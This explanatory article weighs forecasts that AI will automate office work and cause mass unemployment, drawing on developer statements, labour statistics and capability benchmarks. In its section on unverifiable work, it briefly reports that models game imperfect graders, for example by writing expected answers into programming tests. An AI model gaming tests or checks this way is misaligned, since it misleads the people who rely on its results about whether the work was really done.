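# Would automating all computer-based work within five years cause mass unemployment?

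## The claim, its terms and the steps of the argument

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines taking over paid work. Workers and economists have argued about it since the first mechanised factories. Large language models revived the argument in the 2020s. These AI systems learn from vast amounts of text and can now write, program, analyse documents and operate a computer. Several people who build them expect AI to do nearly all intellectual work done on a computer by about 2030, and some of them expect unemployment of 10 to 20 percent to follow. Many economists doubt the unemployment forecast even where they accept the automation forecast, because a machine that can do a task does not necessarily put anyone out of work.

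### What the developers said

The best-known version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In May 2025 he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He was thinking especially of technology, finance, law and consulting. Axios drew on his and others' fears to sketch a sequence in which firms first stop opening new positions, then stop filling the ones people leave, and only then replace the staff they have. According to Anthropic's data at the time, people mainly used its models for augmentation, meaning help with work they still did themselves. Amodei expected companies to shift towards handing whole tasks to AI in "as little as a couple of years or less".

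In the same month, two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, made a different claim in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Bricken said he expected white-collar tasks to be automated within five years even if AI progress "totally stalls". Douglas agreed, saying that the existing training algorithms would be enough if developers had enough of the right kinds of data. They reasoned that employers spend so much on salaries for office work that it would be worthwhile for a developer to collect examples of each task and train a model on the tasks one by one, however laborious that became.

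Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave a much shorter timeline in February 2026, when he told the *Financial Times* that within 12 to 18 months AI would automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff do at a computer. Journalists soon reported this forecast about tasks as one about jobs, as in Notebookcheck's headline *AI could automate most white-collar jobs within 18 months*.

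People often quote these statements together as if they were one prediction, and they are not. Amodei spoke about jobs, and about one part of the white-collar workforce, and he was alone in giving an unemployment rate. Douglas and Bricken spoke about tasks, with a condition attached. Suleyman also spoke about tasks, and his window closes in August 2027, while the other two run to May 2030. It is quite possible to believe Douglas and Bricken entirely and expect no mass unemployment at all. Patel, in that same conversation, suggested that the average person's wages might go up, since physical labour would become the scarce partner of very productive machines. (Douglas was gloomier. He foresaw perhaps a decade in which people had lost their jobs and the robots and medicines that would make everyone richer had not yet arrived.)

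Amodei's position has moved since. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the forecast of one to five years and called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*). He also said he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the lost ones. By May 2026 he sounded more hopeful. On stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, he argued that when AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent can grow to fill the worker's day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, notes that Amodei undercut this almost at once by adding that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology and may strain the economy's usual ways of adjusting.

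A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei repeated the warning without a percentage. He wrote of a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, which might be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. In *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), from the same month, Anthropic conceded that it cannot say how much displacement to expect. In September it published three scenarios for the US job market instead of a single forecast, and Jassem (2026) charted them in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*. The earlier confidence about the scale and timing of job losses has gone, but Amodei has described the same mechanism throughout: AI can substitute for thinking in general, and it improves faster than labour markets adapt.

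People in the AI industry also disagree. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in May 2026 that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected by then, and that he was "delighted to be wrong", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). That same week Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference at the Vatican that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later.

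### Tasks, jobs and the unemployment rate

Much of this disagreement comes from using related terms interchangeably. A task is one piece of work, such as checking a contract for a missing clause. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do, and an occupation, such as paralegal, is a group of similar jobs. Computer-based work is work whose inputs and outputs all pass through a computer, so a person could do it from anywhere with a connection. A paralegal's job is mostly computer-based, but it also includes tasks that aren't, such as comforting a frightened client in person or carrying a filing to the courthouse.

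Automation means that a machine does a task to the required standard without a person. Displacement is the transfer of a task from workers to machines. Neither word implies that anybody is out of work. If a law firm moves a third of its paralegals' tasks to AI, the displacement is the same whether it dismisses a third of the paralegals or keeps them all to handle more cases or do work they used to skip.

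Unemployment has a narrower meaning in official statistics than in conversation. US statisticians count people as unemployed if they have no job, could start one, and have looked for one in the past four weeks. The labour force is the employed plus the unemployed, and the unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is unemployed. People who have given up looking are counted in neither the unemployed nor the labour force.

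Suppose, for example, that a town has 100 people in its labour force, of whom 95 work and 5 are looking for work, so unemployment is 5 percent. If ten workers lose their jobs and all of them look for new ones, the rate rises to 15 percent. If five of the ten stop looking, they leave the labour force, and the rate is 10 out of 95, or 10.5 percent. In both cases, 85 people are working.

The unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work. This omission matters more for AI than for most shocks. A 60-year-old accountant who retires early after a layoff is not counted as unemployed, and neither is a graduate who cannot find a first job and goes back to university. AI could therefore destroy a lot of office work while the unemployment rate rose only a little. The share of adults in work is the better number to watch alongside it, since it falls whether or not people keep looking.

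### How many people, and how much unemployment

"White-collar" can refer to groups of different sizes. The broadest is the cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office), which employ 62.4 percent of US workers. That figure is too large for the claim at issue because it includes nurses, surgeons and schoolteachers, as well as shop cashiers, whom the official classification puts under sales.

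A closer match is the share of jobs that people can do entirely from home. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, economists at the University of Chicago, estimated it early in the Covid pandemic. They used survey data on what each occupation involves and ruled out those that require, for example, working outdoors every day or operating vehicles and machinery. The remaining occupations made up 37 percent of US jobs and 46 percent of all wages. Even this probably overstates the amount of purely computer-based work, because Dingel and Neiman counted nearly all teaching as feasible from home, although young children were hard to teach remotely in 2020.

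A sensible threshold for mass unemployment is a rate of 10 percent or more that lasts for years. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* treats the Great Depression as the only time on record when US unemployment lingered above 10 percent. The rate reached roughly 25 percent in 1933 and stayed above 10 percent for most of that decade. It also rose slightly above 10 percent in late 1982 and reached 14.8 percent in April 2020, but both times it fell back below 10 percent within a year. After the financial crisis it peaked at 10.0 percent in October 2009, and in June 2026 it was 4.2 percent. The low end of Amodei's range would match the 2009 peak, but permanently, and the high end is not far short of the 1933 rate. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, expected a rise of about half a percentage point while workers adjust.

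The US labour force is about 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4.2 to 10 percent would mean about 10 million more people unemployed, and a rise to 20 percent would mean about 27 million more. If all of them came from cognitive occupations, which employ about 100 million, one worker in ten in those occupations would have to lose a job and stay out of work to reach 10 percent, and about one in four to reach 20 percent. If they all came from the 60 million or so people who can work wholly from home, the shares would be one in six and nearly one in two.

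The same arithmetic can test whether the two halves of Amodei's original statement are consistent. Suppose that one cognitive worker in five, or 20 million people, holds an entry-level job (he did not define the term, so this is only an illustration). If half of them lost their jobs and, on the harshest assumption, none found another, unemployment would be just over 10 percent, the low end of his range. Reaching the high end, 20 percent, would take 27 million lost jobs, which is more than all the entry-level workers in the example. AI would have to replace workers well beyond the entry level, or there would have to be a recession as well, as laid-off workers stopped spending.

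### The four premises

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, breaks the case for mass unemployment into three premises: AI will be able to do the vast majority of white-collar tasks, employers will prefer it and lay off large numbers of people as a result, and new jobs will not make up for the old ones. The middle premise joins two things that can come apart, since a firm may adopt AI enthusiastically and lay off nobody. It is clearer to work with four:

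1. AI can do the work.
2. Firms hand the work over within the period.
3. This reduces the number of people employed in those occupations.
4. The people displaced do not soon find other work.

Tawil's example of the supermarket checkout kiosk helps separate the premises. The kiosk has to work. The supermarket has to buy it, which it may put off for years because the old tills still function or because shoppers steal. Suppose it then replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one attendant. Three jobs are lost, because people do not buy many more groceries when checkout gets cheaper. The third premise might fail for a service that customers would buy far more of at a lower price. Even when the jobs are lost, unemployment rises only for as long as the three cashiers are looking for work.

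That last step depends on how long people stay out of work as well as how many lose their jobs. The number of displaced people who are unemployed at any moment is roughly the number displaced each year multiplied by the years each takes to find other work. If AI displaces 5 million Americans a year for five years and each finds work within six months, about 2.5 million of them are unemployed at any one time, and the unemployment rate rises by 1.5 points. If the same technology causes the same layoffs but each person needs two years to find work, the number builds up to 10 million and the rate passes 10 percent. The speed of displacement also matters for the second premise. Spread over forty years, 10 million displacements come to 250,000 a year, which retirements alone could absorb.

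So the conclusion needs all four. Because it does, it is less probable than any one of them. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the conclusion at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. (Denying a premise defeats this argument for mass unemployment. It does not rule out mass unemployment, which an ordinary financial crash could bring about.)

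This does not settle the matter in the doubters' favor, for two reasons. First, none of the premises has to hold completely. On the figures above, mass unemployment would take lasting job loss for about a tenth of cognitive workers, so it could happen even if some office tasks always need a person. Second, the premises are not independent. The stronger the AI, the more firms save by handing work over to it, and the more likely it is that AI can also do the jobs displaced workers would have moved into. The economist Anton Korinek told Transformer that intelligent machines would learn newly invented jobs faster than people could, leaving workers with "nothing to switch to". If he is right, sufficiently strong evidence for the first premise is also evidence for the fourth, and the 80 percent figures should rise together.

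### Three camps

Tawil sorts the participants into three loose groups, and the four premises show where each of them gets off.

The group Tawil calls the alarmed accepts every step of the argument. He includes Amodei, Korinek, Suleyman and Altman, though he was writing in April 2026, a month before Altman said he had been wrong. As Tawil describes them, they expect AI to do many work tasks reliably within five to ten years, and expect job creation to be too weak or too slow to keep up. Tawil's timeline for the group is much longer than Amodei's one to five years or Suleyman's 18 months.

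The patient deny that the first two premises will hold within the next ten years. This group includes the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think AI is a "normal technology" comparable to electricity or the internet, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. They argue that current systems do not learn on the job as an employee does, that they fail in ways that force someone to check everything, and that companies take years to rebuild their procedures around any new tool. Most of them say AI will take decades to transform office work, and the fourth premise looks much weaker if there are decades to adjust.

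The excited dispute the last two premises. They hold that cheaper output raises demand for the parts of a job that only people can do, which would stop occupations from shrinking, and that the income saved goes to other purchases and new businesses, which hire workers. But the group is split. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that "technology doesn't destroy jobs and never will". The economist David Autor thinks that AI could restore middle-class work if people use it well, and calls this an argument about what is possible and "not a forecast". His position is compatible with a fairly high probability of things going badly, so it is a bit misleading to count him as an opponent of the alarmed.

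Members of the excited camp also disagree about how good AI will get. Autor's side tends to rely on the patient camp's view that many jobs contain a long tail of tasks that resist automation, which would keep people in demand. The venture capitalists mostly expect very capable AI soon, as Amodei does. Another leap in what the models can do would therefore settle very little between Amodei and Andreessen, who disagree about the third and fourth premises.

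## Whether AI could do all computer-based work within five years

Douglas and Bricken base their forecast on an existing training method, reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a checking procedure rewards successful attempts, and each reward makes the model more likely to repeat what it did.

### Why data might be enough

A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge but does not make it very reliable at completing tasks. Developers then used to refine the model by asking people which of two answers they preferred. In the interview with Patel, Douglas called people rather bad judges of this, partly because they tend to favour the longer answer. He credited the recent progress to rewarding models for results that a computer can check, such as a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. In May 2025 he thought this method had been conclusively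 shown to work only in mathematics and competitive programming.

According to the argument, reinforcement learning can also work for office tasks. Computer work consists of files, messages, clicks and keystrokes, so a developer can record how people do it and recreate the setting in software, where a model can practise thousands of times. Someone can also check the results of much of this work, for example whether the accounts balance, the claim matches the policy or the website stays up. Where a model can practise and its results can be checked, reinforcement learning improves it, and nothing in the method stops the improvement at human level. Douglas pointed to the programs that learned Go and chess this way and overtook every human player. To train a model to run a payroll, a developer therefore needs a large stock of payroll problems and a way to mark them. New ideas would help, but the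 argument does not depend on them.

One difficulty is that a model learns nothing from a task it never completes. Douglas replied that language models already partly know how to do most office tasks, so they sometimes succeed from the start. Where they don't, a developer can pay experts to split the task into steps and mark each one, or buy more computing power and let the model keep trying until it earns the reward for completing the whole task. Patel asked whether this meant spending a decade training skills one by one. Douglas treated that as a question of cost, which he thought was trivial compared with the salaries at stake.

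Paying for practice material to train AI on an occupation is probably worthwhile if the occupation is large. If 50,000 people do a job at $60,000 a year, employers spend $3 billion on it annually, and a developer could put $50 million into practice material and hope to recover it quickly. If 500 people do the job, the wage bill is $30 million, and the investment makes no sense unless skills learned elsewhere carry over. So even if such training works, the case that AI could do computer-based work is much stronger for common tasks than for rare ones.

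Developers are acting as if they believe AI could do all computer-based work within five years. Meta has begun to capture its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Start-ups build virtual workplaces, with an inbox, a chat program and a browser, in which a model can practise a whole office job.

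### Scoring occupations by how easily AI could learn them

Those examples come from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), which turns that reasoning into a score for every US occupation. The researchers had a language model rate 17,951 task descriptions, covering 894 occupations, from the government's database of what each occupation involves. The model first decided whether each task needs a physical body, and the 43.9 percent it judged to need one scored zero.

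Each remaining task received eight marks from 1 to 10 for how well it suits reinforcement learning. Two of the marks correspond directly to Douglas and Bricken's conditions: whether anyone can verify the result, and whether a developer can cheaply simulate the setting. The others cover how much of the relevant information the model can see, how much the task varies from one case to the next, how long the chain of decisions runs, how soon and how finely feedback arrives, whether software can operate the tools directly, and whether the work leaves a product to grade. With S as the average of the eight marks, the score of a task is

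(S − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

so that an average mark of 7 gives a score of about 67. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with the more important tasks weighing more.

Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks at about 75. Dishwashers and stonemasons score zero. Among broad groups, computer and mathematical occupations average 56, office and administrative support 53, and construction 8. Chief executives score lower than their paperwork would suggest because their work is hard to simulate or grade. Power plant operators write little but score high because their instruments give immediate feedback. Mid-level staff are more exposed (43) than entry-level staff (37), which fits somewhat poorly with Amodei's focus on entry-level jobs.

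The formula averages the marks, so a high one can make up for a low one. This is a weakness when assessing whether AI could do all computer-based work within five years. A task whose result nobody can verify, with a 1 for verification and an 8 for everything else, scores 68. That is not far below a payroll clerk's work, although a model without a usable reward has very little to learn from. Mental health counselling is a likely example. Counsellors score slightly above the median occupation, even though Tomei and Klein Teeselink chose the outcomes of psychotherapy as their example of something professionals cannot agree how to judge. Verification was also one of the two lowest marks across all the digital tasks.

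They also had two other language models score the tasks, and the occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with the originals. That makes the index stable, but all three models could share a mistake, and nobody has yet compared the scores with what developers have managed to train. As its makers stress, the index shows where displacement pressure may fall, and forecasts neither when it will arrive nor how many people will have jobs afterwards. (Other exposure scores, which mostly rate what current models can help with, belong with the question of what firms use AI for.)

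### Measuring ability by the length of the task

To find out what models can already do, the most watched measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50 percent time horizon: the time people typically need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt a collection of mostly software tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model tries each task six times. METR then fits a curve that gives the probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

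p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b(ln t − ln h)))

Here h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. If b were 1, the model would reach 80 percent success only on tasks a quarter as long as h or shorter, so the length of task it can handle depends heavily on the reliability required.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time the model spends on them, which is usually much shorter. It is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

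In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Since then the horizon has grown faster than forecast and become harder to measure. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that it would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year, with 40 hours as an optimistic figure (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours because METR's collection had so few long tasks. METR (2026) had enlarged the collection only in January, from 170 tasks to 228, and had increased the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

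In November METR published new results on a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is consistent with the growth from 50 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months, which is a factor of 48, or about five and a half doublings.

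In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) recalculated METR's results for 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI. Growth through that range therefore took little added ability, while a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours took much more. This makes the early part of the curve look too impressive, but not the recent part. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

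If the trend continues to May 2030, when Douglas and Bricken's five years end, the horizon would reach about 130,000 hours at 3.6 months per doubling, which is more than a working lifetime. At seven months per doubling, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025, it would reach about 2,600 hours, or well over a year of one person's work. If the length of clean software tasks were the only obstacle, the first premise would very likely hold at either pace.

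### Tests closer to office work

METR's own staff reject that inference. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program can score the results, whereas most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. The staff expect time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers a much wider range of work. Professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and film editors, supplied tasks from their own work, with the files needed to do them. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's product with a professional's, without knowing which was which. In the first round the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did as well as the professional or better in just under 48 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71 percent for GPT-5.2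 that December and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

By contrast, the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, found that the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of projects. The researchers bought 240 finished projects from freelancers, in fields including game development, architecture, video animation and data analysis, and gave AI agents the same briefs. Work counted as acceptable if evaluators judged that a reasonable client would accept it.

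The results differ more because of the kind of product and the standard it had to meet than because of timing or task length. Both come from the same autumn, and half the projects took the freelancer under 12 hours, while the average GDPval task took about seven. A GDPval report can succeed if an expert slightly prefers it, whereas a project might require a complete animation, with sound and working files, that a client would pay for. The 2.5 percent figure is out of date, since METR's horizon was still a few hours at the time. But the gap is a good reason not to read GDPval's 83 percent as the share of office work that AI can do. In GDPval, someone has already worked out what the task is and gathered the material, which is the hard part for many professionals.

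The evidence on software now includes real projects as well as benchmark scores. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude translated its roughly 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. (Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun.) Someone reading 500 lines an hour would need about six months of full-time work just to read the original, so the engineer cannot have checked the new version by reading it.

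People contributed mostly before and around the translation. They had spent years deciding what Bun should do, so the old program was a complete description of the new one, and they had written thousands of automated tests to check it. They also decided to make the change, chose the language, and remained responsible for judging whether the result was fit to use. The port is strong evidence that AI can do very large pieces of skilled work, and it is close to an ideal case for the data argument because the goal was exact and the check was automatic. Few office projects begin with an exact goal or automatic tests.

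### Uneven ability and real assignments

OpenAI has measured how well agents handle less tidy assignments. In September 2026, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. A second report under the same title, published in November, covered the work OpenAI's researchers hand to agents. Between March and October, agents' unaided success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

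Agents' performance varies widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding for inference, the running of finished models. Both tasks are in the same field and the same company, yet an employer who sees an agent do the first very well learns little about how it will do the second.

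In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these data to examine real assignments inside the laboratories, requiring 80 percent reliability instead of 50. He found that agents could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates on METR's scale for the same models were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would imply.

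This is a serious objection to using METR's chart to measure progress on office work, but a weaker objection to the five-year claim. Going from 16 minutes to an eight-hour day takes just under five doublings, and going from 9 minutes takes just under six. With three and a half years left until May 2030, a doubling every seven to nine months would be enough, which is no faster than METR's average pace before 2026. Reaching a working month at the same reliability would need a doubling every four to five months. So Naam's figures are compatible with agents that reliably do a day's work by 2030, but they make agents that can be left alone for a month look much less certain.

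### Context and learning on the job

An experienced employee knows things that nobody has written down, such as which client always pays late or why the old system must not be restarted on a Friday. None of the tests above covers this tacit knowledge. METR compares models with people who are also new to the task, such as a fresh hire or a contractor, and notes that a person who knows the project would be much quicker. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to less than eight hours of an established employee's work.

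Giving a model access to old emails, tickets and drafts could help it learn a job's unwritten rules. It can read more of these records in an hour than a new employee could in a month. This works better for fully remote jobs, where all the inputs pass through a computer, than for the larger number of office jobs where people settle things in person.

Learning is a harder problem. A person who makes a mistake can work out why, or hear from a boss what went wrong. Patel raised this with Douglas and Bricken as a possible flaw in the whole approach, since a model that fails during training often gets no signal except the failure. Training also normally stops once a model is in use. The model can write notes to itself, but the notes don't change the model. Bricken answered that human learners also depend on scaffolding, from homework split into parts to weekly meetings with a manager, and that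 agents had begun to fetch their own context and store facts in a memory. AI also has an advantage over people in that every copy of a model has whatever the model learned in training.

In METR's tests, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the model starts each task afresh, so they cannot measure whether a system would improve over a year in a job. The sceptics' claim that employees owe much of their value to this kind of improvement remains plausible. But AI may not need to learn as people do if developers release a better model every few months.

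### Long projects and work that nobody can check

Running a project takes more than completing week-long tasks, because the person in charge must also notice when the goal is wrong, drop what isn't working and decide what to do next. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Here "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the estimate. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and researchers interviewed for its November report complained about agents' poor judgment and "AI slop".

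These complaints point to the weakest part of the data argument. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for much office work nobody can say quickly, or at all, whether the result was right. Douglas conceded this when he guessed that AI would help to win a Nobel Prize before it wrote a Pulitzer-worthy novel, because scientific work can be checked at more points.

METR's November report included tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none good enough to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, from the patient camp, said he was not surprised. But scores on such tasks are rising too. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the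 bar" for designing tests, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. METR used too few of these tasks to draw a trend line yet.

Developers can partly get round the problem. A panel of experts can write a marking scheme for a legal memo, and another model can apply it thousands of times. Tomei and Klein Teeselink count this as a legitimate form of verification. It should work tolerably for products on which professionals agree, as GDPval's graders must often do. It helps less with choosing a strategy, because the result takes years to appear and depends on many other things. A model trained against an imperfect marker may also learn to get high marks without doing the work well. Douglas mentioned that models already do this on programming tests by writing in the expected answers.

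### Two long forecasts and what has happened since

In April 2025, a month before Douglas and Bricken spoke, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. They expected much slower progress, with a complete substitute for remote workers arriving around 2045 or later. Erdil argued that AI still lacked several basic abilities, including coherence over long tasks and competent use of a computer, and that each earlier advance had required an enormous increase in computing power. He argued that computing power could not keep growing at the same rate much beyond 2030, since it would soon require too large a share of the economy.

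(They were hardly sceptics about the method. They had just founded a company, Mechanize, to build the practice environments that the data argument calls for.)

AI has become able to stay coherent over long tasks much sooner than Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast suggested. The best horizon was one or two hours when they made it and is now about a week, which removes one of their main reasons for expecting a long wait. Other forecasters also underestimated progress. Cotra, who tracks these measurements for a living, conceded after seven weeks that her software forecasts for all of 2026 were much too conservative. But Erdil and Besiroglu were forecasting a complete substitute for human workers, which would need abilities that are still in doubt, above all learning on the job and judgment in open-ended work. The argument about computing power also cannot be tested yet, because it concerns the years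 after 2030.

AI may also reach this point sooner by speeding up its own development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, though it could not run a controlled experiment. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Achieving that would not mean AI could do all office work, but it would make forecasts of 2045 much less plausible, because the system could work on the abilities AI still lacked.

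### Most tasks or all of them

Douglas considers a "drop-in" AI white-collar worker almost certain within five years and very likely within two. There is good evidence for a much weaker claim, that AI will be able to do most of what office workers do. Much computer-based work consists of tasks that many people perform, with clear instructions and a product that others can judge. Models already match professionals on many of these tasks in blind comparisons, and the range of tasks they can do keeps growing. There is no known reason for the method behind these gains to stop working on similar tasks. It would be surprising if AI could not do most computer-based tasks, counted one by one, by May 2030.

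There is no comparable evidence that AI could do all computer-based work within five years. This would include rare tasks that no one would profit from training AI to do, decisions that nobody can grade, and months-long responsibility for work whose goals change along the way. AI has been tested little on such work or has done poorly. Some recent forecasts were too cautious, which is a reason to leave the possibility open, and a much better automated researcher could change the odds quickly. But for now the claim is an extrapolation from work that can be checked to work that cannot. Whether AI can do all of a job's tasks or only most of them could decide whether the job survives, since a few remaining tasks may be enough to keep a person in it.

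## From what AI can do to what firms use it for

A firm can leave a task with its staff for years after a machine has become able to do it. The second premise in the case for mass unemployment is that firms will instead hand office work over to AI by about 2030. Much of what people cite for that premise is about what AI can do rather than what firms use it for. A headline about jobs "at risk" may rest on the claim that AI can help with a task, that it could do the task alone, or that it has replaced the people who did it.

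### Five stages for a task

It helps to separate five things that may be true of a task:

1. It is exposed: AI could speed it up or do part of it.
2. It is technically automatable: a machine can do it to the required standard without a person.
3. It is cheaper to automate than to leave with a person.
4. Firms have automated it.
5. No paid worker does it any more.

Each month, an accountant at a mid-sized manufacturer might match the bank statement to the company's ledger, book supplier invoices, write a commentary on the results, value the stock in the warehouse and prepare papers for the auditors. Nearly all of this work is exposed to AI, which can at least draft the documents and check the sums.

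Less of it is technically automatable. Matching the bank statement to the ledger can be automated because both are digital and the balances either agree or don't. Valuing the stock may not be, if she has to walk to the warehouse to find out that half the pallets at the back hold parts for a discontinued pump.

Whether automation saves a firm money depends on how often it does the task and on the costs of setup and mistakes. Suppose that matching one bank account to the ledger takes an employee an hour, which costs the firm $50. An AI system does it for $1, the employee spends ten minutes checking the result ($8), and the mistakes that slip through cost $6 on average, so the firm saves $35 each time. If connecting the system to the bank and the ledger costs $20,000, a company that matches 20 accounts a month recovers the money in under two and a half years, while a company that matches one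 a month needs 48 years. If instead one run in fifty goes wrong and each error costs $3,000, mistakes alone average $60 a run, more than the $50 for the employee's hour.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a general rule. A firm that minimises its costs gives a task to AI when AI is cheaper than a person after a charge for risk is added to the cost of each. The risks of AI are unreliable output, breaches of regulation and damage to the firm's reputation, while those of people include errors, absence and resignations. The rule is theoretical, and the paper has no data on how large the charges are in practice, but it explains why a firm might keep a person on a task even when AI costs a fraction of their salary.

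Even when the calculation favours AI, somebody has to buy the system, connect it and change the monthly routine. After the accountant's firm has done this, people may still be paid to do the task, because other firms do it by hand and someone has to clear the entries the software could not match. Accounting programs have matched bank statements automatically for many years, yet accountants still spend time on reconciliations.

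### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University made the best-known estimate of this kind in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of computerisation, meaning a probability above 70 percent, perhaps within a decade or two. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. Then they trained a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations, using nine features such as how much originality, negotiation or manual dexterity the work requires.

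"The Future of Employment" (2013) estimated a 94 percent probability that the jobs of accountants and auditors could be computerised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.3 million accountants and auditors in 2012 and nearly 1.6 million in 2024.

This does not quite refute Frey and Osborne, who were estimating technical possibility and said they were not predicting how many jobs would be lost. Newspapers reported their scores, which belong to the second stage above, as if they described the fifth. But the scores were also flawed because they treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same automatable work, whereas most people's jobs include some tasks that are hard to automate. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) recounts that later researchers who looked at tasks instead of whole occupations put the share at high risk at 9 to 14 percent across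 the OECD countries.

### Rating tasks instead of occupations

The ratings that most current research uses come from Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a study led from OpenAI. For each task in the US government's database of occupations, they asked whether access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, gave the answers. A task scores

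- 1 if a language model alone would halve the time,
- 0.5 if this would need additional software built on top of the model,
- 0 otherwise.

An occupation's score is an average over its tasks. On this measure, about 80 percent of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent had at least half.

The question is about saving time, so the ratings describe only the first stage. A task that takes an accountant 30 minutes instead of 60 counts as fully exposed, even though she still does it.

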